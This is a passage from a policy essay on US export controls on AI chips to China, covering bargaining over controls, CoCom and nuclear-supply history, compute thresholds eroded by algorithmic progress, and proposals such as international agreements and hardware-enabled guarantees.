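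The fourth argument is that a president who can lift a control can ask China for something in return. That is useful if China values the concession, gives something of lasting worth for it, and would lose the benefit if it broke the deal.

The 2025 exchange of chip-design software for rare earth magnets met most of these conditions. American manufacturers needed the magnets urgently, China wanted the software, and Washington could have blocked new licences and updates if China had stopped supplying magnets. But the United States gave up a new control only to regain a supply of magnets that it had been able to buy before the trade dispute.

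Something similar happened that autumn, after BIS extended the Entity List to companies owned by listed firms. China announced sweeping new controls on rare earths in October, and in November both sides suspended their measures for a year. The United States delayed its rule partly to undo retaliation the rule had helped provoke. China could still retaliate again. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

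The H200 decision looks like a poor trade. When President Trump announced it, he described a payment to the US government but no Chinese concession. Beijing then kept most of the chips out. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group told Reuters that Beijing was "pushing to see what bigger concessions they can get", though officials may also have wanted to protect Huawei. In either case, Beijing was not willing to give up much for what Washington had offered.

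The Trump–Xi meetings of May and September 2026 produced more: a Board of Trade, a $30 billion framework for reducing tariffs, better communication about AI risks and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Restraint on chips may have helped, but nothing published shows that China agreed to any of this in return for a concession on a particular control.

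The next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, suggests that such restraint is not always necessary. Trump reportedly put off some tougher limits beforehand because he did not want to "insult China just before you get there", according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. But his administration announced the remote access rule three days before the meeting. China threatened countermeasures, yet the two leaders met warmly and agreed to draw up a plan for stable relations. It is too early to know whether the truce will survive the rule.

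A statutory ban could even strengthen a president's bargaining position. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that negotiators can benefit from being unable to concede, because the other side gains nothing by pressing them. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, told NDTV that "Trump is Xi's best option" for stopping further controls. He would be less useful to Xi if only Congress could allow Blackwell sales. But in an emergency, such as China cutting off rare earths completely, the president would have one fewer thing to offer, and Congress might take weeks to act.

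The bargaining argument is a good reason to leave presidents discretion over controls they can restore later, such as those on software updates or company ownership, but a weak reason to let them trade away advanced chips, which Washington cannot take back.

### Narrow controls and what their supporters would accept

Some critics have reservations about the controls but do not oppose them, though the two positions are easy to confuse. American Action Forum supports limits on compute but expects them to slow China rather than stop it, and worries about lost market share and compliance costs. In a commentary, Howell notes a bipartisan consensus in 2022 that national security required at least some controls, and objects mainly to their later expansion. People with these views could accept a lasting ban on the most powerful chips, but they want the list of restricted chips to be short and officials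 to correct its mistakes.

Sacks and Nvidia regard widespread sales of American technology as the aim and restrictions as exceptions that the government must justify. They could most easily accept a durable control that covered only the very best chips or military buyers, let the president waive it, and expired after a year or two. Each renewal would take a new Act, which 41 senators could usually block.

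Periodic review suits the narrower position better than a sunset clause. Every two years, BIS could publish evidence on Chinese chip production, smuggling and the costs to American companies, and then recommend changes. If nobody acted on the review, the control would stay in force. A sunset clause also makes officials reconsider the control, but it lets the control lapse if there is political deadlock.

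The two camps may also agree on more than their arguments about chips suggest. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Sacks helped to write, called for stronger controls on chipmaking equipment. The case for selling chips is probably most coherent when combined with withholding the tools to make them, since this aims to keep China buying American chips without helping SMIC catch up. Its weakness is that it depends on Beijing letting Chinese companies buy the chips.

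### Thresholds that move with the technology

A moving threshold would answer the objection that Congress cannot keep technical limits up to date. President Trump informally suggested one in November 2026, when he told Fox News that the United States could allow Blackwell sales to China in two or three years, once the chips were no longer the most advanced. Mathur reports that the administration had refused Nvidia's request to sell them sooner.

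Congress could turn that idea into a formula. It might, for example, let BIS license chips with up to 30% of the TPP of the most powerful chip on general sale:

ceiling = 0.3 × TPP of the leading chip

With Nvidia's B300 at 54,000, the ceiling would be 16,200, just above the H200's 15,832. If a later chip reached 108,000, the ceiling would rise to 32,400, still too low to allow the B200. A simpler version would allow any chip to be sold three years after its release. BIS would only publish the result each year, so the limit could change without a new vote or the official discretion that supporters of a statute want to remove.

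A formula would need safeguards. A chipmaker could raise the ceiling by releasing an expensive chip that hardly anyone bought, so only chips sold in large numbers should count. Memory bandwidth would need a separate limit. And because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by ordering more of them, the law would also have to cap the total computing power each country could buy.

A threshold that rises with the leading chip makes sense if the controls are meant to keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones, but it could be a serious mistake if they are meant to slow the spread of AGI. Suppose the first AGI takes 100,000 of the newest chips to train in 2029, and the law allows chips to be exported after three years. A Chinese company could then lawfully buy the same cluster in 2032, or a smaller one that did the same work if training methods had improved. To prevent that, the threshold would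 have to stay fixed, or fall as training needed less compute.

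## Do control regimes fail politically before they fail technically?

People who disagree about chip controls often share a suspicion that governments give up on them too easily. The strong form of this claim is that most control regimes lose their effect first because the authorities loosen them, and only later because the target evades them or no longer needs what is being restricted.

People usually claim only in passing that control regimes fail politically before they fail technically. Sanders, an analyst interviewed by The Cipher Brief, says America could reduce chip smuggling to negligible levels and that this "only requires the political will to do so". An opinion piece in The Business Times warns that "statutes the executive implements reluctantly tend to bend". Elizabeth Warren said at Jensen Huang's Senate hearing in December 2026 that a main question was "why our government let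 him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025), Belfield called the chip controls the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" and thought governments would probably keep strengthening them. Five months later, President Trump allowed H200 sales to China. Chatham House argues in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and that smuggling is only part of the reason. The political scientists Lind and Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), think controls tend to grow until officials can't enforce them and allies start to defect, which combines political and technical failure.

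Sanders's version is hard to test. A government that spent enough could stop almost any smuggler, so if too little effort counts as political failure, nearly every failure is political. A fairer definition counts a loss as political only if officials allowed it, or if they knew about it, could have stopped it and chose not to. The claim then implies that political losses should come first and be large enough to matter, and both can be checked against history.

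### CoCom, 1949–1994

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, ran the West's Cold War embargo on militarily useful technology for the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The Jamestown Foundation describes it as a gentlemen's understanding without a treaty. Members met in Paris and decided by consensus, but each government enforced the decisions through its own laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls*.

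A company that wanted to sell a listed item had to ask its government to seek an exception from CoCom. CoCom decided by consensus, so any other member, including the United States, could veto the sale. But CoCom could not punish a government that ignored the rules.

CoCom's first big losses were political. Its members cut the control list heavily in 1954, after the Korean War. In 1957 Britain unilaterally dropped the stricter rules for China, and most other members soon followed. According to Lind and Mastanduno, CoCom then worked reasonably well through the 1960s with a fairly narrow list.

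Discipline weakened again during the détente of the 1970s, when relations between the superpowers improved. A member could get an exception by showing that an item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to reach a military user, and the number of exceptions rose into the thousands a year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union precision ball-bearing machines that probably improved its missile guidance. As the United States requested more exceptions, its allies did too.

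Soviet evasion was also well under way. In 1963 the KGB set up a directorate to acquire Western technology, and by the early 1980s about 1,000 of its agents were doing this worldwide. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that Soviet intelligence operations had supplied about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. That figure overstates evasion, because some of the information came from open sources.

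The Defense Department estimated that Soviet acquisition had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The department wanted tighter controls, so its estimate deserves some caution. Still, evasion had probably become at least as damaging as official exceptions by the mid-1980s.

The best-known violation of CoCom's rules involved both political and technical failure. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with eight computer-guided machines for milling propellers, according to Wikipedia's *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter propellers, and NATO found Soviet submarines much harder to track. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered after learning that French companies were already selling similar equipment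 in breach of the rules. The French government defended those sales partly by saying that CoCom "did not work very well". France's tolerance of those sales helped persuade Toshiba to evade the control.

Political decisions also restored the embargo. According to the National Academies, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to allow the Soviet Union no exceptions to the general embargo. That policy lasted until 1989. When the Toshiba case became public in 1987, the United States called an urgent meeting in Paris to tighten enforcement.

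But governments could also keep too many products on the control list. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy "at a thousand different places", as The Economist put it. Such a control fails technically because officials are unwilling to loosen it.

In May 1990 the United States itself proposed changes to CoCom's lists and procedures, according to a separate National Academies report. CoCom closed in March 1994. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Moves to Simplify Overseas Technology Sales* reports that CoCom's members had not agreed on a successor but promised to keep their restrictions on military goods in the meantime. Governments chose to close CoCom, but it is hard to call that a failure, because the Soviet Union no longer existed.

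CoCom's history therefore partly supports the claim. Political losses came first, but evasion continued for decades alongside them and may have done more harm. The harm would have been greater if the Soviet economy had made better use of what its spies obtained. Lind and Mastanduno argue that Soviet factories struggled to absorb foreign technology, whereas Chinese companies are good at it.

### Nuclear supply

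Controls on nuclear technology are a popular model for chip controls. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. It credits export controls with helping to make catastrophes involving weapons of mass destruction rare, and cites the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for exporting nuclear materials and equipment.

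The group's clearest political failure came in 2008. Since 1992 its members had generally refused to sell reactors and fuel to any country other than the five recognised nuclear powers unless it accepted international inspections at all its nuclear sites. India did not accept them, but under strong American pressure the members agreed by consensus to exempt it. The American government wanted a closer partnership with India, partly to balance China, and American companies hoped to sell reactors there. India promised to open its civilian reactors to inspection and to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. Critics pointed out that imported fuel for power stations would leave India more of its own uranium for weapons.

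That exemption is often cited as a case of politics undoing a working control, and in one sense it was, because India was short of uranium at the time. But the original safeguard had failed technically 34 years earlier, in 1974, when India exploded its first nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries created the group in response.

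Pakistan's programme also began with evasion. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a company that enriches uranium. He went home in 1975 with knowledge of centrifuge designs and of the companies that made the parts. Pakistan then bought many components separately, including some too ordinary to appear on control lists. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. A factory in Malaysia made some of the parts for Libya, and American and European authorities intercepted a shipment of them in 2003.

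Pakistan also benefited from politics, because the United States needed its cooperation during the Soviet war in Afghanistan. From 1985, American law made aid depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents did so until 1990, despite growing evidence about the nuclear programme. This reduced the penalty Pakistan faced for evading the controls, though it doesn't explain how Pakistan got its centrifuges.

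Most countries never built a nuclear bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but North Korea became only the ninth when it tested its first device in 2006. Supply controls are part of the reason. In the 1970s, for example, American pressure helped stop France from selling South Korea a plant for extracting plutonium. But Japan, Germany and Sweden had the industry to build weapons and chose not to, for reasons that included alliances, treaty commitments and public opinion, so not every country without a bomb is a success for supply controls.

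The nuclear record mostly contradicts the claim that control regimes fail politically before they fail technically. India and Pakistan both obtained what they needed before suppliers or their allies relaxed the rules. The record also suggests that a regime can survive both kinds of failure and still limit proliferation if few countries are determined to get around it.

### AI chips since 2022

The chip controls had a technical weakness from the start. They depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through other countries and stop restricted companies from renting similar compute. Ansari points out that the controls provide none of these abilities. Nvidia found another gap within months by designing the A800 and H800 to fit under the limits.

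The table classifies the main changes by immediate cause. "Technical" means companies had found a way around an existing rule, and "political" means officials were responding to lobbying, diplomacy or a change of government.

| Date | Change | Direction | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First countrywide limits on chips and tools | Tighter | Security concerns; no comparable rule had failed yet |
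| October 2023 | New thresholds, and licences for 43 more countries | Tighter | Technical: redesigned chips and suspected resale |
| December 2024 | Controls on memory and more tools | Tighter | Technical: evasion through other countries and uncontrolled equipment |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter | Mixed: diversion risk and worry about large clusters abroad |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter | Mixed: a redesigned chip, during a trade dispute |
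| Spring 2025 | Licence requirement for chip-design software | Tighter | Political: trade dispute |
| May 2025 | Diffusion Rule not enforced | Looser | Political: new administration, with protests from industry and allies |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales and chip-design software allowed again | Looser | Political: trade talks and lobbying |
| September 2025 | Entity List extended to subsidiaries | Tighter | Technical: listed companies could buy through firms they owned |
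| November 2025 | Extension to subsidiaries suspended | Looser | Political: trade truce |
| December 2025 – January 2026 | H200 sales allowed | Looser | Political: lobbying, revenue and relations with China |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule; Megaspeed and six other companies added to the Entity List | Tighter | Mixed: rented compute and suspected diversion, amid a scandal |

Loosening a rule always takes a political decision, so the reasons for tightening are better evidence of which kind of failure came first. BIS tightened the controls in October 2023 and December 2024 in response to companies that had already found ways around them. Large technical losses therefore preceded the first major retreat on chips, which came in May 2025, 31 months after the controls began. The main early exception to this order was in chipmaking tools, where BIS exempted Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese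 plants from the start.

A gap in a rule starts as a technical failure, but it becomes a political one if officials know about it and could close it but don't. Nvidia announced the H20 soon after the October 2023 rule, yet BIS did not require a licence for it until April 2025. In 2024 China legally imported about 1 million chips that Nvidia had downgraded for the Chinese market, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*. The analyst Gregory Allen complained that companies never stopped looking for loopholes while the government made only "one update per year".

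Rented compute is harder to classify because BIS has changed its interpretation of the law. It used to advise that selling computing capacity was outside its rules. It now says that its October 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" based in China already covered data centres that served such companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If the new interpretation is right, BIS left its own rule largely unenforced for three years, which was a political failure. Otherwise, the rule had a gap that BIS took three years to fill.

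According to a New York Times account summarised by Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then moved to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed on the Entity List only in November 2026. If investigators prove diversion, the controls will have failed technically, though politics may explain part of the delay in stopping it.

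### Why the evidence overstates political failure

A count of known failures will miss more evasion than loosening, because governments publish most of their decisions and smugglers hide what they do. Lind and Mastanduno wrote in September 2025 that journalists had identified about $1 billion of Nvidia chips smuggled to China during Trump's second term. Nvidia's legal H20 sales to China came to $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025 alone. Nobody knows what share of the smuggled chips journalists have found, but if it were only one in five, the smuggling would total $5 billion, slightly more than that quarter's legal sales.

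The same problem affects the apparent order of events. A waiver has a date, but evasion often becomes public years after it starts. Toshiba delivered its milling machines between 1982 and 1984, but the case did not become public until 1987. Khan left the Netherlands in 1975 and did not publicly confess to selling nuclear technology until 2004. A historian writing in 1980 would have known about many of CoCom's exceptions but much less about the KGB's purchases. The present record on AI chips probably has similar gaps.

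Some political decisions to loosen a control may also have technical causes, as when leaders believe, rightly or wrongly, that the target has already found a substitute. Nvidia and its allies in the White House made this kind of argument when they said that banning American chips would leave the Chinese market to Huawei.

If Chinese substitutes were the main reason for loosening controls, we would expect officials to have allowed sales of the weaker chips that Huawei could replace and kept restricting the ones it couldn't. The H20 decision fits that pattern fairly well. The H200 decision fits less well, because the chip had more than six times the H20's TPP and Chinese buyers were eager for it. Belief in Chinese substitution may have influenced that decision, but lobbying, revenue and diplomacy probably mattered more.

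Political choices can also cause failures that look technical. An agency with too few investigators catches fewer smugglers, but the government chose the agency's budget. Huang wrote in Statement of Jensen Huang (2026) that "no company alone can stop smuggling". That is reasonable, but it puts more responsibility on a government that has underfunded enforcement.

### What drove the tightening of late 2026

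A political failure was partly reversed in November and December 2026. Because three things happened within a few weeks, this does not show that the system reliably corrects itself.

The first was a scandal. As Lau and colleagues recount, The New York Times revealed on 29 October that American intelligence officials regarded Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive close to Jensen Huang, as a Chinese intelligence asset. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her and was out of his job for 11 days. He says he never believed she was a spy. The second was the midterm election on 3 November, in which the Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. The third was the annual defence bill, which gave Congress a way to pass chip controls before the year ended.

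Much of the work was already done by then. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts almost unanimously by March, and the Senate's draft defence bill included both by July. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the remote access rule as "long-awaited". BIS issued the 132-page document 17 days after the Times report, so officials had probably written much of it before the scandal broke.

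But the defence bill alone can't explain the result. The GAIN AI Act reached the same stage of negotiations in 2025, when Nvidia and the White House persuaded Congress to drop it. In 2026 Nvidia reportedly lobbied against the new measures too, yet negotiators kept them. The election and the scandal were new that year.

The effects of the election and the scandal are hard to separate because the two began five days apart. The election gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms before Democrats took over in January. Both parties already supported the bills, so the new majority probably changed the deadline more than the number of votes. The scandal damaged the bills' most effective opponent and led Brian Mast to release the H200 licensing records. The scandal seems the most likely reason the package survived this time, although the preparatory work made a quick response possible.

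The remote access rule is an odd example of institutions working well, because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it rather than the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly led criticism of how Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick enforces the controls. A rule that depends on one part of the administration prevailing over another may weaken when the people involved leave.

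A control adopted after a scandal or crisis can still last. CoCom's ban on exceptions after the invasion of Afghanistan, which rested on an agreement with allies, survived for about nine years. Congress wrote its satellite restrictions into statute, and they lasted about fourteen. The 2026 measures could also last, but their legal form is unsettled. Lau and colleagues describe the AI OVERWATCH Act's updated ban on the best chips as permanent, while Eastland reports that it would last at least 18 months. As of 4 December, Congress had passed none of the three bills.

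### Losses that politics cannot reverse

Restoring a rule does not necessarily undo the effects of weakening it. BIS can immediately stop approving licences and can stop a foreign data centre from renting chips to a Chinese company in future. But no rule can recover a chip from an uncooperative buyer in Shanghai, or erase a model that a company has already trained on rented chips.

How permanent a loss is also depends on the technology. A delivered chip remains useful for years but falls behind as newer ones appear. A chipmaking machine may last longer, though its owner may need foreign parts and engineers to keep it running. Trained model weights and centrifuge designs are even harder to contain because people can copy them.

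BIS approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but most never arrived. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to October 2026. At about $27,000 each, that would be roughly 89,000 H200s, or about a tenth of the number BIS approved, and some of those had to stay outside mainland China. Deliveries were low largely because Beijing had restricted purchases, so most of the political failure was still reversible when Nvidia stopped shipping.

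The 1 million downgraded chips that China imported in 2024 were a larger loss by this measure. If they were all H20s, each with a TPP of 2,368, their combined processing power equalled that of about 150,000 H100s:

1,000,000 × 2,368 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 150,000

The 89,000 H200s would equal 89,000 H100s, because the two chips have the same TPP. This comparison is rough, since it ignores memory and the age of the chips. But it suggests that more compute may have reached China through a gap that BIS was slow to close than through the H200 decision, which attracted far more attention.

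### Where the claim holds best

Controls are most likely to fail politically first when the product is large, rare and dependent on its maker. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* notes that companies produce chipmaking tools in small numbers and that the tools are heavy and hard to move, install and maintain. Chips are small and factories make millions of them, so smugglers can hide them much more easily than an ASML lithography machine.

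Lithography fits this pattern well. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, and China obtained most of its older DUV machines through lawful sales. Satellites are similar, since a company can't secretly launch an American satellite on a Chinese rocket. Presidents lost control of that technology by granting waivers. For products like these, the main danger is that a government will permit the sale.

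Controls on know-how and small components are more likely to fail technically. Khan could carry centrifuge knowledge home, and the KGB could collect designs without moving a factory. Controls on individual AI chips have the same weakness. But a cluster for training a leading model may need 100,000 chips, a large building and a lot of electricity. Assembling one without any government noticing would be much harder than smuggling a few servers, so official permission or neglect matters more for large clusters.

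Which failure comes first also depends on how soon AGI arrives. Lind and Mastanduno argue that controls on supply bottlenecks work best in the short term, before the target adapts. If AGI arrives within a few years and training it takes a very large cluster, government decisions will probably do more than smuggling to determine who can build that cluster. If AGI takes twenty years, China may have its own chips by then, or training may need far fewer chips, and the controls could fail technically even if no government loosened them.

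## How far to rely on governance and how far on technical means

The longer a control has to last, the more chances politicians have to drop it and the more time engineers have to get around it. A threshold set in processing power also weakens even if nobody changes it, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

### How quickly a fixed threshold weakens

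Consider 750 H100s, about the most that a foreign data centre may rent to a Chinese company without a licence. Each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. If the company gets 40% of that speed in practice and trains for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the total is

750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third every year, the same run would do nine times as much useful work in two years, equal to about 2 × 10²⁵ of today's operations. That is close to the usual estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. If methods improve sixfold a year, the figure is about 8 × 10²⁵. The comparison with GPT-4 makes the threshold look stricter than it is, because OpenAI trained that model with the methods of 2022. Four years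 of threefold annual progress would make the same compute 81 times as effective, so 750 H100s could probably already train a better model than GPT-4.

The company could also train for longer. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) calculates that runs of more than about 4.5 months make little sense at present, because a developer who started later with newer chips, better methods and more money would overtake them. A company limited to 750 H100s would gain only better methods by waiting. If methods improve threefold a year, the same reasoning implies that it could usefully train for about 11 months, which would give it nearly four times as many operations as the 90-day run.

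The table shows how much depends on the rate of progress. The last column uses an invented figure of 10²⁸ operations for reaching AGI with today's methods. The largest training runs have probably passed about a hundredth of that amount.

| Yearly improvement in methods | What the 90-day run equals after two years | Years until it equals 10²⁸ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 9 × 10²⁴ | 12.1 |
| 3× | 2 × 10²⁵ | 7.6 |
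| 6× | 8 × 10²⁵ | 4.7 |
| 10× | 2 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 |
| 60× | 8 × 10²⁷ | 2.0 |

Researchers have published estimates across this whole range. The most widely used figure is about threefold, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several estimates near it, including a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold, while *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports a newer estimate of about sixfold. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The sixtyfold figure comes from MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

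The estimates disagree partly because developers rarely publish how much compute they used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly, got results from twofold to 400-fold, and called the method quite unreliable. The studies also measure different things. The sixtyfold estimate tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute. This is probably the most relevant measure for proliferation, since a follower can use what the leaders have already discovered. A follower can also train on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of that model's training compute.

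Other evidence suggests that a company with a small cluster would gain less than these numbers imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a tiny run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Two changes that help mainly at large scale could explain most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that methods would have seemed to improve much less if developers had not kept adding compute. But the 2025 paper extrapolated to 10²³ operations from experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸, and a small developer could still gain through better data or distillation. Planners should probably prepare for gains anywhere from twofold to tenfold.

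### Whether it is enough to control the frontier

The compute used for the best models is also rising. The largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, and improved methods help a company with 100,000 chips as well as one with 750. If AGI needs far more compute than today's models, a rule covering only the largest clusters could slow its spread for years, provided officials kept adjusting the rule.

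Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that it is enough to govern this moving frontier, because developers with the most compute would stay ahead and could use their better models to defend against weaker ones. Whether this is enough depends on the danger. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a developer whose spending grows exponentially with one on a fixed budget. They prove that the gap between the two eventually closes on any measure with a ceiling, such as a test marked out of 100. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap lasts unless performance grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute).

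Military advantage over a rival tends to have no upper limit, so a lead in compute could keep its value. The ability to make a particular biological weapon is closer to a fixed threshold, and a group that has reached it gains little from improving further. AGI is also a fixed threshold, because it is defined by human performance. If methods keep improving, a small developer will eventually reach it however far ahead the leaders are, and the leaders' defences will then have to be good enough to handle what that developer can do.

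### Four answers to political fragility

People who expect governments to lose interest in controls propose four different responses, all of which need a political decision. Some would strengthen the institutions and seek agreements between states. Others would build enforcement into hardware, so that agreed rules outlast changes in political mood. A third group would accept that controls are temporary and use the time they provide. A fourth group thinks neither politics nor hardware will hold, and that someone will have to use aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what its developers intend, to stop unsafe AGI projects.

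| Answer | Decision it still needs | Who could reverse it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements between states | Governments agree on limits and let rivals check them | Any major party, by leaving or refusing inspections | The race resumes, with large clusters already built |
| Rules in hardware | Governments require the chips, choose who signs the rules and keep updating them | A state that can make its own chips, or enough of the signatories | One side may escape the rules while others remain bound |
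| Buying time | Governments or companies use the delay for safety and defences | Officials who lift the controls, or executives who give the chips other work | The same danger arrives later, and people are little better prepared |
| Aligned AI against unsafe projects | A government authorises an AI to act against other developers | Its leaders until the AI acts, and perhaps nobody afterwards | War, dictatorship or loss of control over the AI |

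### Agreements that rivals can check

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These steps could help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but they fall far short of limiting what either side may train.

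Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes what such a limit would require. States would ban training runs above a set size, move all sizeable clusters into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also have to restrict research into more efficient training, or the limit would soon lose its effect. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks any pause longer than a few months would need some research restrictions. Governments might have to keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work, which is far more intrusive than licensing chips.

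Rivals can check a large site more easily than a small one. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s use 70 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide. But 750 of them use about half a megawatt, no more than many factories. Each cut in the threshold therefore makes outside detection less useful. The tools that could replace it, such as metering inside the chip and cryptographic proof of what a company trained, are not ready yet. The EU applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but it has no independent technical way to check the figures companies report.

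Barnett suggests that if states could not trust monitoring, they could switch off their chips and let rival inspectors confirm that the machines had no power. This method is crude, but its results would be much easier to believe than a software report. Switching off the chips would also stop all their useful work, so governments would probably accept it only in an emergency.

Barnett also rates 15 ways governments could lose the option to restrain AI. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including continued progress in methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. None of the five is in his political category, where he rates company influence, weak enforcement and refusal of inspections as reversible. These are one researcher's judgements, but they fit the history of chip rules, which governments have often restored after relaxing them.

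A lapse in political support for the controls does the most harm when someone trains a dangerous model while it lasts. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Even a government that deleted such a model would have trouble convincing its rivals that no copy remained.

### What Aarne and Petrie propose

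Aarne and Petrie's report makes the most detailed case for implementing an international agreement in hardware. It is about flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are secure processors that would check what an AI chip does. The report describes two kinds of agreement. In the first, chips would run whatever their owners want but provide proof of what they had done, and a state that stopped providing proof would face retaliation. In the second, the chips would block forbidden work, such as a very large training run for a model that has not passed safety tests.

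The stricter version needs a way to change the rules. A few major states or blocs, called approvers, would hold cryptographic keys, and chips would accept new rules only if every approver had signed them. Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months, so owners would have to install the latest one. If the approvers could not agree on new rules, a majority might extend the old ones, which would keep one state from shutting down everyone's chips by withholding its signature. No government could cancel the rules overnight. A state with its own chip factories could start making unrestricted chips, but that would take time, giving the others a chance to react.

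The proposal depends on several things beyond the chips themselves:

- **A design that rivals trust.** States could develop it together, or make two processors that must agree before the chip runs.
- **Supervised factories.** Inspectors might test one chip in every 1,000. If someone had altered 1,000 chips, they would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one.
- **Control of older chips.** Governments would have to register existing chips and prevent anyone from collecting enough of them for a large secret cluster.
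- **Willingness to punish.** Intelligence agencies would look for secret data centres, and other states would have to act on what they found.
- **Rules that a chip can check.** The authors concede that this rules out many kinds of misuse, because looking for flaws in software is the same computation for an attacker as for a defender.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to argue that states would keep to an agreement. Two blocs choose whether to comply or race. Complying is worth 1 to each of them, winning a race is worth *W*, and losing is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. If *p* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the chance that the first bloc to cheat wins a race that doesn't, cheating is not worthwhile as long as

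*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1

With *W* at 1.5 and *p* at 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater has at least a 74% chance of winning. The paper suggests that quick detection could keep the chance below that. But the threshold is sensitive to the paper's assumptions. If a bloc values victory at 2, the threshold is 56%. The paper also concedes that states would probably rather lose to a rival than be destroyed. If losing is worth 0.5 in the main example, the threshold falls from 74% to 61%.

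The report also gives the wrong level of risk above which cheating is never worthwhile. It uses 1/*W*, but its own inequality gives 1 − 1/*W*. For a bloc that values victory at *W* = 4, the risk would have to exceed 75%, not 25%. The main example does not depend on this mistake.

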